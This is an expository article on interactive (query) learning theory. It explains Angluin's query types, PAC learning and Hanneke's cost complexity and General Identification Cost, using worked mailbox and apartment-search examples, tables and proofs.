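# Learning from a human teacher when each type of question has its own price

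## Learning by asking questions: the setting and its terms

Interactive learning, which much of the machine-learning literature calls active learning or query learning, is the study of learners that choose what to ask. Usually, a learning program receives a batch of examples with the right answers and looks for a rule that fits them. An interactive learner starts with few answers or none and gets the rest by asking a teacher, who is usually a person. Answering takes the teacher's time, so most of the theory is about how little a learner can ask and still find the right rule. The problem arises wherever expert judgement is scarce, from reading X-rays to overseeing AI systems.

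The formal framework goes back to *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), in which the computer scientist Dana Angluin described a learner that can ask about an unknown rule only in certain fixed ways. Later work has kept most of her vocabulary, which can be explained with the example of an ordinary mailbox.

### A mailbox with 1,025 possible rules

A woman looking for a flat has 1,024 alerts in her mailbox from a letting agency, which sends her one for every flat that comes free. No two of the flats are the same size. Her mail program has to find out which alerts she wants by asking her questions. The program is the *learner* and she is the *teacher*. In the basic model, all her answers are true.

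A *concept* is a rule that labels every item 0 or 1. Here the items are alerts, with 1 for wanted and 0 for unwanted. The *concept class* is the set of rules that the learner considers possible before it asks anything. Suppose the program assumes that only floor area matters to her and that she wants every flat above some minimum size. If the alerts are numbered from the smallest flat to the largest, each possible rule is a cutoff *t*, meaning that she wants only the alerts numbered *t* or higher. Since *t* can be any whole number from 1 (she wants them all) to 1,025 (she wants none), the class holds 1,025 concepts. The concept she has in mind is the *target*.

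The program can learn the right rule only if the class contains it. If she also cares about balconies, no cutoff is right, and the program will either run out of rules or settle on a wrong one. Settles (2009) points out in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that most of the theory assumes that some rule in the class fits perfectly and that the answers contain no errors.

The *version space* is the set of concepts consistent with every answer so far. It starts as the whole concept class, and the learner's job is to shrink it by asking questions whose answers rule out concepts.

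### Membership, positive example and equivalence queries

In a *membership query*, the program asks for the label of one item it chooses. For example, it shows the woman alert 512 and asks whether she wants it. She says no. This rules out every cutoff from 1 to 512, because under any of them she would have wanted that alert, and leaves 513 possible cutoffs.

With a *positive example query*, the learner names a set of items and asks for any item in it labeled 1. The program asks for an alert she wants among the first 600, and she picks number 580. The cutoff must then be 580 or lower, which leaves the 68 cutoffs from 513 to 580. If she had wanted none of the 600, she would have said so, which would have placed the cutoff above 600. Angluin studied the same request under the name "disjointness query", though she mostly let the learner name only sets that were themselves concepts in the class.

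In an *equivalence query*, the program proposes a whole concept and asks the teacher whether it is the target. The teacher says yes or returns a counterexample, an item on which the two differ. For example, the program proposes cutoff 550. The teacher says this is wrong and points to alert 560, which the program would keep and she would throw away. That leaves twenty cutoffs, 561 to 580.

She could have given different answers to the last two questions and still been truthful. She could have chosen alert 600 instead of 580 and objected with alert 550 instead of 560, but the program would then still have had 50 cutoffs to sort out. Angluin requires a learning method to succeed whichever counterexample it receives, and methods are usually measured by how they perform with the worst truthful answers they could get.

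The number of questions sometimes also depends heavily on which rules the learner may propose. Suppose the class changes so that the teacher wants exactly one of the 1,024 alerts. If the program may propose only rules from the class ("it's number 37"), an unhelpful teacher can reject them one at a time, and by Angluin's argument the program needs 1,023 questions in the worst case. If it may also propose that she wants no alerts, which is a rule outside the class, it needs only one question, because the only possible counterexample is the alert she wants.

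People answer some of these types of question better than others. Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly, since answering yes means confirming that the rule is right for every possible item. In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) study how to learn a user's tastes by asking questions, and they also consider membership queries easier to deploy. But membership queries can be hard to answer when the learner invents the items. Settles recounts that Baum and Lang had people label handwritten characters composed by a program, and many of the images were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol. One remedy is to let the learner ask only about real items. The finite set of unlabelled items it may ask about is called the *pool*, which in the example is the mailbox.

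### What the learner gains by choosing

Suppose the program can use only membership queries and must find the cutoff exactly. The labels change from 0 to 1 somewhere in the row of alerts, and the program needs the labels of the two alerts on either side of that change. If it picks alerts at random, it will query about 683 of the 1,024 on average before it has both labels.

Binary search needs far fewer questions. The program asks about the alert in the middle of the remaining range, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats. The version space shrinks from 1,025 cutoffs to at most 513, then 257, then 129, and after ten answers to at most two. An eleventh question decides between them. (If the program knows beforehand that she wants at least the largest flat, there are 1,024 cutoffs and ten questions are enough.) No other scheme of yes-or-no questions has a better worst case,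 because ten answers can come out in only 1,024 ways. Doubling the number of alerts in the mailbox adds only one question.

Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* starts from this example and then shows how easily the advantage disappears. Suppose the woman also rejects flats that are too big, so that she wants the alerts from some number *a* to some number *b*, or none. These rules are called *intervals*, and the earlier rules with a single cutoff are called *thresholds*. If she wants only one flat, or none, each "no" removes just one of the single-flat candidates, and the program may have to ask about all 1,024 alerts, whatever order it chooses. If she wants a quarter of the alerts, about four random questions, on average, turn up a wanted one, and a binary search on either side of it finds the two ends. The number of labels needed therefore depends on the target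 as well as on the class, and the hard part is finding the first wanted alert.

### Exactly right and approximately right

So far the program has had to do *exact learning*, which ends when the target is the only concept left in the version space. A mail filter doesn't need to be this accurate, because nobody would mind if it misjudged one alert in a hundred.

*PAC learning*, short for "probably approximately correct", is the looser standard, introduced by Leslie Valiant in 1984. It assumes that items arrive at random from some fixed source, here the agency's stream of alerts. The *error rate* of a concept is the probability that it mislabels the next item. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must end with a concept whose error rate is at most ε. The definition in *A Survey of Quantum Learning Theory* (Arunachalam and de Wolf, 2017) requires this for every target in the class and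 every source of items. So ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the maximum allowed chance of ending with a concept that exceeds it. Some allowance for failure is unavoidable because a random sample is occasionally very unrepresentative of its source.

In the threshold example, suppose ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. A program that cannot choose its questions collects *m* random alerts with their labels and sets its cutoff at the smallest flat she wanted among them. It misjudges more than 1% of future alerts only if none of the sampled alerts fell in the 1% of the stream just above her true cutoff. The probability of this is at most 0.99 to the power *m*, which drops below 0.05 at *m* = 299. An interactive learner can take the same 299 alerts without labels, as its pool, and use nine questions to run a binary search over the 300 places where the cutoff could fall. The answers determine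 the other 290 labels, so the guarantee is the same.

Angluin used similar arithmetic to replace the equivalence query, which experts can't be trusted to answer. The learner tests a rule on random items that the expert labels, instead of asking whether the rule is right. A rule with an error rate above 1% passes 299 such checks less than 5% of the time. A learner that proposes several rules in turn needs somewhat more checks for each later one, to keep the combined risk under δ. With this method, the learner can no longer claim that its rule is exactly right.

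The number of random labels needed to learn a class depends on how flexible its rules are. The usual measure of this flexibility is the *VC dimension*, written *d* and named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can label a single alert as wanted or unwanted, depending on the cutoff. With two alerts, no cutoff can make the smaller flat wanted and the larger one unwanted, so *d* = 1. Intervals can label two alerts in all four ways, by covering both, either one or neither. They can't label three alerts in every way, because an unbroken range that includes the first and third must also include the second, so *d* = 2.

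Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels on randomly drawn examples that PAC learning needs grows in proportion to *d*/ε. Settles reports that one method of choosing which examples to label reduces this to the order of *d* log(1/ε), under fairly strong assumptions. But the mailbox example shows that *d* can be a poor guide to the number of labels needed. Thresholds and intervals differ by only one in VC dimension, but exact learning from membership queries took 11 labels for thresholds and 1,024 for intervals in the worst case.

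### Counting questions and adding up prices

Every figure so far has been a number of questions, and theorists have mostly measured learning this way since 1988. Angluin's own bounds are counts. In *Queries Revisited*, a tutorial on the results that followed, Angluin (2001) uses eight "dimensions" of a concept class, including the VC dimension, to bound the number of queries that learning takes. Arunachalam and de Wolf define the *query complexity* of a class as the number of membership queries that the best learner needs for the worst target. Alanazi and colleagues consider a human user and describe keeping the number of queries small as the way to lighten that user's burden.

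The number of questions is a fair measure of effort when they are all of one kind and about equally hard, but often they aren't. In Settles's examples, flagging an email as spam takes almost no effort, while marking the people and organisations in a simple news story can take half an hour. Labelling one minute of recorded speech takes about ten minutes for the words and nearly seven hours for the individual sounds. If we only count labels, a method that saves a hundred spam flags looks as good as one that saves the phonetic labelling of a hundred one-minute recordings.

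The gap widens when the learner can mix types of question. The woman can say whether she wants alert 512 by glancing at one message, but she may have to read much of a set of 600 alerts to find one she wants. Steve Hanneke's *The Cost Complexity of Interactive Learning* (2006) replaces the count of questions with the sum of their prices, and illustrates this by charging $1 for a label and $10 for a positive example.

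At those prices, a positive example query is a waste of money in the worst case when a threshold determines which alerts in the mailbox are wanted. If the program asks for a wanted alert among the first 600, an unhelpful teacher returns number 600 if she wants it. If she doesn't want that one, she wants none of them. Either way, the program learns only what it could have learned by asking about alert 600 for $1. The cheapest option is still to buy eleven labels for $11.

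With intervals, learning from labels alone can cost $1,024, but starting with one positive example query limits the total to $29. The query covers the whole mailbox and costs $10. It either gives the program a wanted alert or shows that there are none, in which case the program is done. If it gives one, two binary searches find the ends of the interval with at most 19 labels in total.

If the mailbox holds only 16 alerts, however, the method that asks fewer questions can cost more. For intervals, labels alone take at most 16 questions and $16, while the method that starts with a positive example takes at most eight questions but can cost $17. Different prices can have the same effect in the full mailbox. Suppose a label takes the woman one second and a positive example takes her an hour. Then 1,024 labels take her about 17 minutes, while the method with only 20 questions takes her more than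 an hour.

To use its teacher's time well, a learner has to know the price of each type of question before choosing what to ask. The problem is then to determine what the learner can identify with a given set of prices and a budget.

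## Listing the questions and setting their prices

Hanneke's 2006 paper presents a model of questions and their prices that covers label requests, requests for examples and anything else a teacher can answer truthfully. Hanneke calls the work a class project on his publication list, and some of its results went into his 2007 master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon.

### A question and its valid answers

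In Hanneke's model, a question is a function that maps each concept to its set of valid answers, meaning the answers that would be true if that concept were the target. In the mailbox example, each possible rule is a cutoff. "Do you want alert 512?" has exactly one valid answer under any cutoff, which is yes if the cutoff is 512 or lower and no if it is higher. A request for a wanted alert among the first 600 can have more than one valid answer. If the woman's cutoff is 598, she can truthfully name 598, 599 or 600. If it is 601 or higher, the only valid answer is that there are none.

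The teacher may return any valid answer, and the learner can infer only that it is valid. If she names alert 600, every cutoff from 1 to 600 remains possible, even if it seems likely that she would have named a smaller flat had she wanted one.

Some models with prices don't cover every type of question. *Average-Case Active Learning with Costs* (Guillory and Bilmes, 2009) describes a game of twenty questions in which each question has its own cost and a single correct answer for each object. Label requests fit this model, but requests for examples don't, because several examples may be equally correct. Equivalence queries don't fit either, because the teacher can choose among counterexamples.

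Hanneke also separates *actual queries* from *effective queries*. An actual query is the question as the learner words it. An effective query is defined only by which concepts each answer would leave possible. For example, "Do you want alert 512?" and "Is your minimum size above that of the flat in alert 512?" are different actual queries. The woman can answer the first by glancing at a message, but to answer the second she has to think about her requirements in general. They are the same effective query, because a no to the first leaves the same cutoffs as a yes to the second, and the other two answers also match. A learner that can use either wording should choose the one with the lower price, so the theory only needs that price.

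### What a price can be

The cost function gives every effective query a price, which is either infinite or above some fixed positive constant. The constant can be tiny, but it has to be the same for all questions, so that a finite budget always pays for a limited number of them. If every price is above one cent, for example, $1 pays for fewer than 100 questions. Suppose instead that there were no minimum price, and the woman wanted exactly one alert out of an endless series. Asking about the first alert costs 50 cents, the second 25 cents, the third 12.5 cents, and so on. The program could go through them in order and find hers for less than $1, but nobody could say beforehand how many questions that would take. If she might also want none of them, the program could keep asking forever without spending the whole dollar.

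The learner can't ask a question with an infinite price, because no budget covers it. The model represents a pool by setting a finite price for labels of items in the pool and an infinite price for labels of anything else.

Counting questions is a special case of pricing them. If every allowed question costs 1 and every other question has an infinite price, the total cost is the number of questions asked. In the earlier example, where the woman wants exactly one of 1,024 alerts and the program can only propose whole rules, the proposal that she wants nothing cost 1 when the program could make it and had an infinite price when it couldn't. A price can also be between 1 and infinity. If that proposal costs $200 and the others cost $1 each, the program can guarantee success for $200. Naming alerts one by one can take 1,023 proposals, so the program should do that only if proposing "nothing"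 costs more than $1,023.

### The cheapest plan against the worst answers

A plan for the learner must specify the first question and, after each possible answer, the next one. Guillory and Bilmes draw such a plan as a tree. Each fork is a question, each branch is an answer, and each path ends at a single remaining concept. The cost of reaching that concept is the sum of the prices along the path. In Hanneke's model, several paths can end at the same concept, because the teacher may have a choice of valid answers.

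The *cost complexity* of a concept class is the smallest total cost that is enough to learn any target, whichever permitted answers the teacher gives. In the tree picture, it is the cost of the most expensive path, in the tree where that cost is lowest. The same plan has to work for every target because the learner doesn't know the target when it starts.

We can also define cost complexity step by step. Write *K*(*S*) for the cost complexity when *S* is the version space. If *S* holds just one concept, *K*(*S*) = 0. Otherwise,

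*K*(*S*) = min over questions *q* of [ price of *q* + max over valid answers *a* of *K*(*S* after *a*) ].

"*S* after *a*" is the set of concepts in *S* for which *a* is a valid answer to *q*, and the maximum covers every answer that is valid for at least one concept in *S*. The learner assumes that each question will get the answer that leaves the most expensive remaining problem, and picks the question for which its own price plus the cost of that problem is smallest. (With infinitely many questions or answers, the minimum and maximum become an infimum and a supremum.) A question that can't separate any of the remaining concepts only adds its own price, so it is never worth asking.

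### Finding one flat among eight

Suppose the woman wants exactly one of eight flats. The program can ask about one flat ("Do you want this one?") for $1. It can also divide the remaining flats into any two parts and ask which part contains hers. This second question costs $*p*, since she may have to look at several flats to answer.

All that matters at any point is the number of candidates left, *m*, because the flats are interchangeable. Write *V*(*m*) for the cost complexity with *m* candidates. A test that gets a yes ends the search, so the worst answer is no, which leaves *m* − 1. The worst answer to a split is the larger part. More candidates never cost less to sort out, so the program should make the larger part as small as possible by splitting evenly. This gives *V*(1) = 0 and, for larger *m*,

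*V*(*m*) = min( 1 + *V*(*m* − 1), *p* + *V*(⌈*m*/2⌉) ),

where ⌈*m*/2⌉ is half of *m*, rounded up.

When *p* = 2, one $1 test is enough to decide between two remaining flats, so *V*(2) = 1. With three flats, testing one leaves two and costs $2 in total, while starting with a split costs $3, so *V*(3) = 2. With four, either choice costs $3, so *V*(4) = 3. The same method gives *V*(5) = 4, *V*(6) = 4 and *V*(7) = 5. With all eight flats, starting with a test costs 1 + 5 = 6 and starting with a split costs 2 + 3 = 5, so *V*(8) = 5. Repeating the calculation for the other prices fills in the table.

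| Flats left | *p* = $1 | *p* = $2 | *p* = $3 | *p* = $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| 3 | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| 4 | $2 | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| 5 | $3 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| 6 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | $3 | $5 | $6 | $6 |
| 8 | $3 | $5 | $6 | $7 |

The number of tests each split saves explains the bottom row. Without any splits, eight flats take seven tests in the worst case, four flats take three, and two flats take one. Going from eight flats to four saves four tests, from four to two saves two, and from two to one saves one. At $1 per split, the program can keep splitting until one flat is left. At $3, only the first split is worth its price. At $4, that split costs exactly as much as it saves, and at any higher price the program should use only tests, which cost $7 in total.

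If the budget is $5, the program can be sure of finding the flat only when a split costs at most $2. For prices from $2 to $4, including those the table skips, *V*(8) is *p* + 3, so a split at $2.10 brings the total to $5.10.

In *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study the same contrast without prices. Their learner gets one yes-or-no answer about each training example, which tells it whether the true label belongs to a subset it has chosen. They give the example of a patient infected by one of several species of bacteria. Each drug works against a known set of species, so trying a drug tests the whole set at once. They measure how hard a set of candidates is to tell apart by dividing the number of successive questions in a plan by the fraction of the sorting that the plan completes, and taking the lowest result over all plans. For eight candidates, this gives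 7 if the learner can only test one label at a time and 3 if it can ask about any subset, which are the two ends of the table's bottom row. Hutton and colleagues count rounds, so a subset question either takes one round or isn't available. The $5 and $6 in the middle of the row appear only when a question can be available but expensive.

It can also be sensible to minimise the expected cost instead of the worst case, as Guillory and Bilmes do, assuming that the learner knows how likely each target is. The two aims can conflict even with eight flats. Suppose each flat is equally likely to be the right one and a split costs $3. Splitting once and then testing has the lowest worst-case cost, $6, and costs $5.25 on average. Testing from the start can cost $7 but averages only about $4.38. A learner with a hard limit of $6 therefore needs the split, but one minimising its total bill over many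 searches should skip it.

### When no finite budget is enough

Prices affect only how much the learner pays when there are eight candidates, but they can determine whether it can identify the target at all when there are infinitely many.

Let the items be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with exactly one of them the target. The learner can test any number for $1. Suppose *K* dollars were the smallest budget that is always enough. After a test gets a no, infinitely many candidates remain, so the problem is as hard as before and still requires a budget of *K* dollars. Then *K* would have to be at least 1 + *K*, which is impossible for a finite number. The learner could eventually reach the target by testing the numbers in order, but no budget set beforehand would guarantee success.

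Two-way splits can't separate infinitely many candidates, even at $1 each. A finite budget buys only a finite number *n* of them, and *n* yes-or-no answers can come out in only 2ⁿ ways.

One positive example query can identify the target when only one whole number is labelled 1. The learner asks for any item labelled 1, and the only valid answer is the target. At Hanneke's illustrative price of $10, this query reduces the cost complexity from infinity to $10. The cost complexity would still be finite at a price of a million dollars. If the price is infinite, the learner can use only tests and splits, and no finite budget is enough.

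Guillory and Bilmes mention the finite version of this question, which lists every object and asks which one it is. Their rules allow it, but they point out that the game is interesting only if a series of cheaper questions can also identify the object. With eight flats and splits at $3, such a question is worth buying only if it costs less than $6.

### What the model takes for granted

The program is given all the prices before it starts. Guillory and Bilmes also assume this, and it is reasonable in one of their examples, where the cost of labelling a document is proportional to its length. The program can measure a document's length, but it can't always predict how hard the document will be to judge. With eight flats and splits at $2, the program can guarantee success for $5 either by splitting once and then testing or by splitting twice and testing once. If a split turns out to cost $4,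 the first plan can cost $7 and the second costs $9. In the basic model, prices also can't depend on the target, although the woman might find a wanted alert faster if she wants most of them.

Prices add up, so asking ten equally priced questions costs ten times as much as asking one, with no allowance for fatigue or the effort of getting started. The model can include discounts by treating a batch as a single question with its own price. For example, the program could pay $1.50 for the labels of two flats in one message, instead of $1 for each separately. Guillory and Bilmes note that batches help only if some of them cost less than their parts, for instance because every request carries a fixed overhead or several people can label at once.

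Hanneke's model also makes the usual assumptions that the answers are true and the target is in the class. *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (2010), which also lets the learner mix any types of question at different costs, calls these together "a limiting assumption". If the woman wants none of the eight flats, a program that only tests will choose the last one left without having asked about it. To guard against this, the program can add "none of them" to the class as a ninth concept. This raises the cost complexity by exactly $1 at every price in the table, for example from $5 to $6 when a split costs $2. However, the learner has to think of the missing rule before it can add it. A false answer can also lead the program to the wrong flat.

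Finally, the learner's computation is free, however long it takes. The eight flats needed only eight values of *V* because they were interchangeable. In general, the learner may have to work out *K* for every version space that could arise, and a class of *n* concepts has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. That is 255 for eight concepts, and a 309-digit number for 1,025 concepts with no helpful structure. Setting all prices to 1 doesn't remove the difficulty. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) defines the number of label requests that a single adaptive strategy needs, whatever the target, to settle the labels of any *m* given items, and describes this number as difficult to compute or analyse directly. Hanneke gets around the problem by bounding the cost complexity using another quantity, the General Identification Cost, which doesn't require a search through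 every possible plan.

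## Finding the least cost of exact identification

The recurrence for *K* is hard to compute even when the learner can ask only for labels and every label costs $1. Suppose the problem is given as a table with a row for each concept and a column for each item. In *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, a survey of learning from labels alone, Bshouty (2017) reports that Hyafil and Rivest proved the problem of finding the smallest sufficient number of labels NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for solving it whose running time stays manageable as the table grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Laber and Nogueira showed that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even an approximation of this number within a factor that grows more slowly than log |*C*|, where |*C*| is the number of concepts in the class.

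Much of the difficulty in finding the least cost comes from the learner and teacher taking turns, since each question can depend on all earlier answers. The General Identification Cost (GIC) avoids this by letting each side move only once.

### A spy with the answer sheet

The GIC is the outcome of a game between the teacher and a spy. The teacher begins by writing an answer sheet, which gives one answer to every question the learner could ask. The spy reads the whole sheet and then buys a set of questions on the learner's behalf. The spy wants the cheapest set whose answers leave at most one concept, and the teacher wants to write the sheet that makes this set as expensive as possible. In symbols,

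GIC = max over sheets *T* of [ min over sets *R* of the total price of *R* ],

where *R* can be any set of questions whose answers on *T* leave at most one concept.

Each answer on the sheet must be valid for at least one concept in the class, but the answers together don't have to fit any concept. In the example with eight flats, the teacher may write "no" beside all eight tests, even though the woman wants one of the flats. The spy's questions may therefore rule out every concept, which also ends the game. If the sheet had to fit a concept, we would learn little from the game about the learner's costs, because the spy would see which flat the woman wants and buy the one $1 test that confirms it.

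In an example with eight flats, a test costs $1 and a split into any two parts costs $*p*. The teacher does best by answering "no" to every test and naming the larger part for every uneven split. The spy can then buy seven tests for $7, or one even split and three tests for $(*p* + 3).

Two splits are also enough for the spy, although the learner needs three to get from eight flats to one. For example, if the teacher's sheet always names the half that contains flat 1, the spy can buy the split that puts flats 1, 2, 3 and 4 together and the split that puts flats 1, 5, 6 and 7 together. Only flat 1 is in both answers. Every possible sheet contains two even splits whose answers share at most one flat, so the GIC is the smallest of 7, *p* + 3 and 2*p*.

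| Eight flats | *p* = $1 | *p* = $2 | *p* = $3 | *p* = $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIC | $2 | $4 | $6 | $7 |
| Cost complexity | $3 | $5 | $6 | $7 |
| GIC × log₂ 8 | $6 | $12 | $18 | $21 |

The middle row always lies between the other two. Hanneke proved that this holds for every finite concept class:

GIC ≤ cost complexity ≤ GIC × log₂|*C*|.

### Why the learner can't pay less than the spy

Suppose the learner's budget is smaller than the GIC. The teacher answers every question from the sheet that costs the spy the full GIC. Whatever questions the learner buys, at least two concepts will fit all the answers, because otherwise the spy could have bought the same questions for less than the GIC. The teacher could have any of these concepts in mind without having lied, so the learner can't identify the right one within its budget.

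The answers on the sheet may contradict each other, but the learner runs out of money before it can find out. With eight flats, splits at $3 and a budget of $5, the learner can afford one split and two tests. If the teacher names a half and then says "no" twice, two flats remain and she could want either.

This argument makes the GIC useful for proving lower bounds, since any single sheet gives one. If the spy has to pay $50 on some sheet, no learner can guarantee success for less than $50, even if another sheet would cost the spy more. But the GIC can be hard to compute. Bshouty notes that even for labels alone, finding the smallest set of items the spy needs is NP-hard.

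### Why log₂|*C*| times the GIC is enough

The upper bound depends on a lemma about the value of a single question. Let *m* be the number of concepts in the version space, with *m* at least 2. There is always some question *q* that, whatever the answer, removes at least

(*m* − 1) × price of *q* / GIC

concepts. The learner has to remove *m* − 1 concepts in total. If the GIC is $10, then some question removes at least a tenth of that number for each dollar of its price.

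To prove the lemma, suppose that no such question exists. Then every question has an answer that removes fewer than (*m* − 1) × its price / GIC concepts from the version space. The teacher writes these answers on a sheet and shows it to the spy. By the definition of the GIC, the spy can find a set of questions with a total price of at most the GIC whose answers leave at most one concept, and so remove at least *m* − 1. But the bounds for these questions add up to at most *m* − 1, so their answers together remove fewer than *m* − 1 concepts. This is a contradiction, so the question must exist.

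Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro had already proved this lemma in *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries* for the case where every question costs the same. In their version, some question always removes at least (*m* − 1)/*d* concepts, where *d* is the number of questions the spy needs. Hanneke's version requires an expensive question to remove more concepts than a cheap one.

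The learner can now ask a question of this kind at every step. Let *H*(*n*) be the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, with *H*(0) = 0. The claim is that a learner with *m* concepts left can finish at a cost of at most GIC × *H*(*m* − 1). This is true for *m* = 1 because the learner needs no more questions.

For larger *m*, assume that the claim holds for every smaller version space. The learner asks the question from the lemma, and the answer removes some number *r* of concepts. By the lemma, the price of the question was at most GIC × *r*/(*m* − 1). This fraction is no larger than

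1/(*m* − 1) + 1/(*m* − 2) + … + 1/(*m* − *r*),

because the sum has *r* terms and none of them is smaller than 1/(*m* − 1). These are the last *r* terms of *H*(*m* − 1). The learner now has *m* − *r* concepts left, and by assumption it can finish for at most GIC × *H*(*m* − *r* − 1), which covers the remaining terms. The two payments together come to at most GIC × *H*(*m* − 1).

At the start *m* = |*C*|, so the total is at most GIC × *H*(|*C*| − 1). This harmonic number is at most log₂|*C*|. For eight concepts, it is about 2.59, while log₂ 8 = 3.

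### Intervals with a $10 request for an example

Hanneke applies the theorem to intervals on the numbers 1 to *N*. A label costs 1, a request for any positive example costs *k*, and no other question is available. For the mailbox with *N* = 1,024 and *k* = 10, if we assume this time that the woman wants at least one flat, there are 1,024 × 1,025 / 2 = 524,800 possible intervals.

The most expensive sheet for the spy has a 0 for every label and names some alert, say number 300, in reply to the request for an example. If the spy buys only labels, he needs 1,023 of them to leave a single possible interval. If he buys only the request, every interval that contains alert 300 is still possible. But if he buys both the request and the label of alert 300, for a total of $11, he finds that no interval fits, because the teacher has named the alert as wanted and labelled it unwanted.

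If the sheet labels any alert 1, the spy has an easier job. That alert belongs to an unbroken run of 1s, and the spy can settle the interval by buying the labels at the two ends of the run and the labels just outside them. This costs at most $4. The GIC is therefore *k* + 1 = $11. (The same formula holds for any whole-dollar *k* from 3 to 1,022.)

So no program can guarantee finding the interval for less than $11. There are fewer than *N*² = 2²⁰ intervals, so log₂|*C*| is less than 20 and the cost complexity is at most $220. Using the harmonic number instead lowers this bound to about $151, and Hanneke gives an argument specific to intervals that lowers it to $50. The earlier plan of asking for an example first and then searching for the two ends costs even less, $29.

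A slightly cheaper plan starts by spending $1 on the label of alert 512. If she wants that alert, the program has its positive example for $1 instead of $10 and needs at most 19 more labels. If she doesn't, the program pays $10 for an example. The example must lie on one side of alert 512, so the interval lies within a stretch of at most 512 alerts, and 17 labels are enough to find its ends. The worst case is $28. The lemma also supports starting with this label. It guarantees a question that removes at least 524,799/11, or about 47,709, concepts per dollar, and the label of alert 512 removes at least 262,144 for $1.

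The $220 bound is so loose because it allows for the spy's whole $11 purchase about twenty times, but the program needs the $10 request only once. After that, it can make all its progress with $1 labels.

If the woman won't answer requests for examples at any price, the spy facing the sheet of 0s has to buy 1,023 labels at $1 each, so the program needs at least $1,023 too. That amount is enough if the program asks about the even-numbered alerts first. If she says no to all 512 of them, she must want a single odd-numbered flat, and 511 more labels are enough to identify it.

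If the request costs $100, the GIC is $101. We therefore know, without examining any plan, that a budget of $50 can no longer guarantee finding the interval, though it was more than enough at the lower price. The plan that starts with alert 512 now costs at most $118. The general upper bound is $2,020, nearly twice the cost of using labels alone, so it isn't useful at this price. If a request costs more than $1,005, the program should buy only labels.

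Exact identification can also become impossible if a necessary type of question is priced too high to ask. Suppose the teacher will give an example when asked but won't label anything. She can then name alert 300 every time, and the program will never learn whether she wants alerts 1 to 600 or 1 to 601. Balcázar and colleagues prove more generally that a finite class can be learned exactly only if, for every two concepts in it, the learner can ask a question to which no single answer is valid for both.

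### Earlier measures, with every question counted as one

Hanneke's GIC extends a series of measures that count questions, most of them designed for particular types of question. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns studied a helpful teacher who picks the examples. Their *teaching dimension* is the number of labelled items such a teacher needs to single out the hardest concept in the class. It is a lower bound on the number of membership queries a learner needs, because the labels the learner has collected by the end would also be enough to teach the target. For the 524,800 intervals, the teaching dimension is only 4, but the learner needs 1,023 labels. Goldman and Kearns only consider labellings that some concept in the class produces, which leaves out the sheet of 0s.

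*Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning* (Hegedüs, 1995) removed this restriction. Its *extended teaching dimension* is the smallest number of labels that leaves at most one possible concept when the items are labelled in the hardest way, even if no concept in the class produces that labelling. This is the spy game with $1 labels and no other questions, and for the intervals it gives the correct answer, 1,023.

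In a 1996 paper, Hellerstein and colleagues studied learners that can also make equivalence queries. A learner can check any labelling it can propose with one question, so only the labellings it can't propose are a problem. The *certificate size* is the number of labels needed to rule out every concept in the class when the labelling is the hardest of these. If the learner may propose only the 524,800 intervals, the sheet of 0s is one of the problem labellings, and ruling out every interval takes all 1,024 labels. If the learner may also propose that she wants nothing, every labelling it can't propose has a 0 somewhere between two 1s. Those three labels rule out the whole class, so the certificate size drops to 3.

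Balcázar Navarro, Castro Rabal and colleagues introduced the *strong consistency dimension* for equivalence queries alone in *The Consistency dimension and distribution-dependent learning from queries*. A teacher who only has to supply counterexamples can avoid revealing the labels of many items, so the measure includes partial labellings that no allowed proposal fits. The dimension is the number of labels from such a labelling needed to rule out the whole class, again in the hardest case.

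Balcázar and colleagues then showed that the last three measures are essentially the same quantity. Their *abstract identification dimension* covers any question answered with labels for some of the items. It equals the extended teaching dimension when the learner has only membership queries, and it differs from each of the other two measures by at most one in their own settings. Their answer sheets are slightly more restricted than Hanneke's, because all the answers must agree with a single labelling of the items, although that labelling may lie outside the class. In the interval example, the teacher would then have to say that the sheet of 0s contains no positive example, and the spy would pay $10 instead of $11.

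A low dimension guarantees that few questions are enough, even if no one has yet written a learning program. Suppose a rule is a list of up to *t* alternatives, such as "has a balcony and allows pets, or is on the ground floor", built from *n* yes-or-no features. The learner may propose a rule and ask two kinds of question: whether everything the rule accepts is wanted, and whether the rule accepts everything wanted. If both answers are yes, the rule is correct. Balcázar and colleagues prove that the dimension is 2 if the learner may propose somewhat longer lists than the target, and that at most 4*nt* questions are enough. With 20 features and three alternatives, that is at most 240 questions, even though the features can be combined in over a million ways.

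Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro (2001) extended this work in *A General Dimension for Exact Learning*. A later version by Balcázar, Castro and colleagues, *A General Dimension for Query Learning*, describes the *general dimension* as covering all sorts of queries, including those that can't be answered with labelled examples. It also covers approximate learning and *statistical queries*, in which the learner asks for an estimated frequency instead of individual labels. All these measures count questions, whereas the GIC adds up their prices.

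### The logarithmic gap

The factor of log₂|*C*| in the theorem is roughly what the learner pays for not having seen the sheet. With the 1,025 possible cutoffs, the spy needs only the two labels on either side of the correct cutoff, so the GIC is $2 and the theorem puts the cost between $2 and about $20. The learner's binary search costs $11.

A sharper analysis can't remove the factor in general. Balcázar and colleagues give examples at both ends of the range. If the woman wants exactly one of the 1,024 alerts and the program can ask only for labels, the spy and the program both need 1,023 labels. At the other end, she might want any set of alerts, and the program can ask only equivalence queries but may propose any set. In their version of the game, someone who knew her answers could propose the right set immediately, so the dimension is 1. The program may need 1,024 proposals, because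 she can correct just one alert each time. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets, so 1,024 is exactly log₂|*C*| times the dimension.

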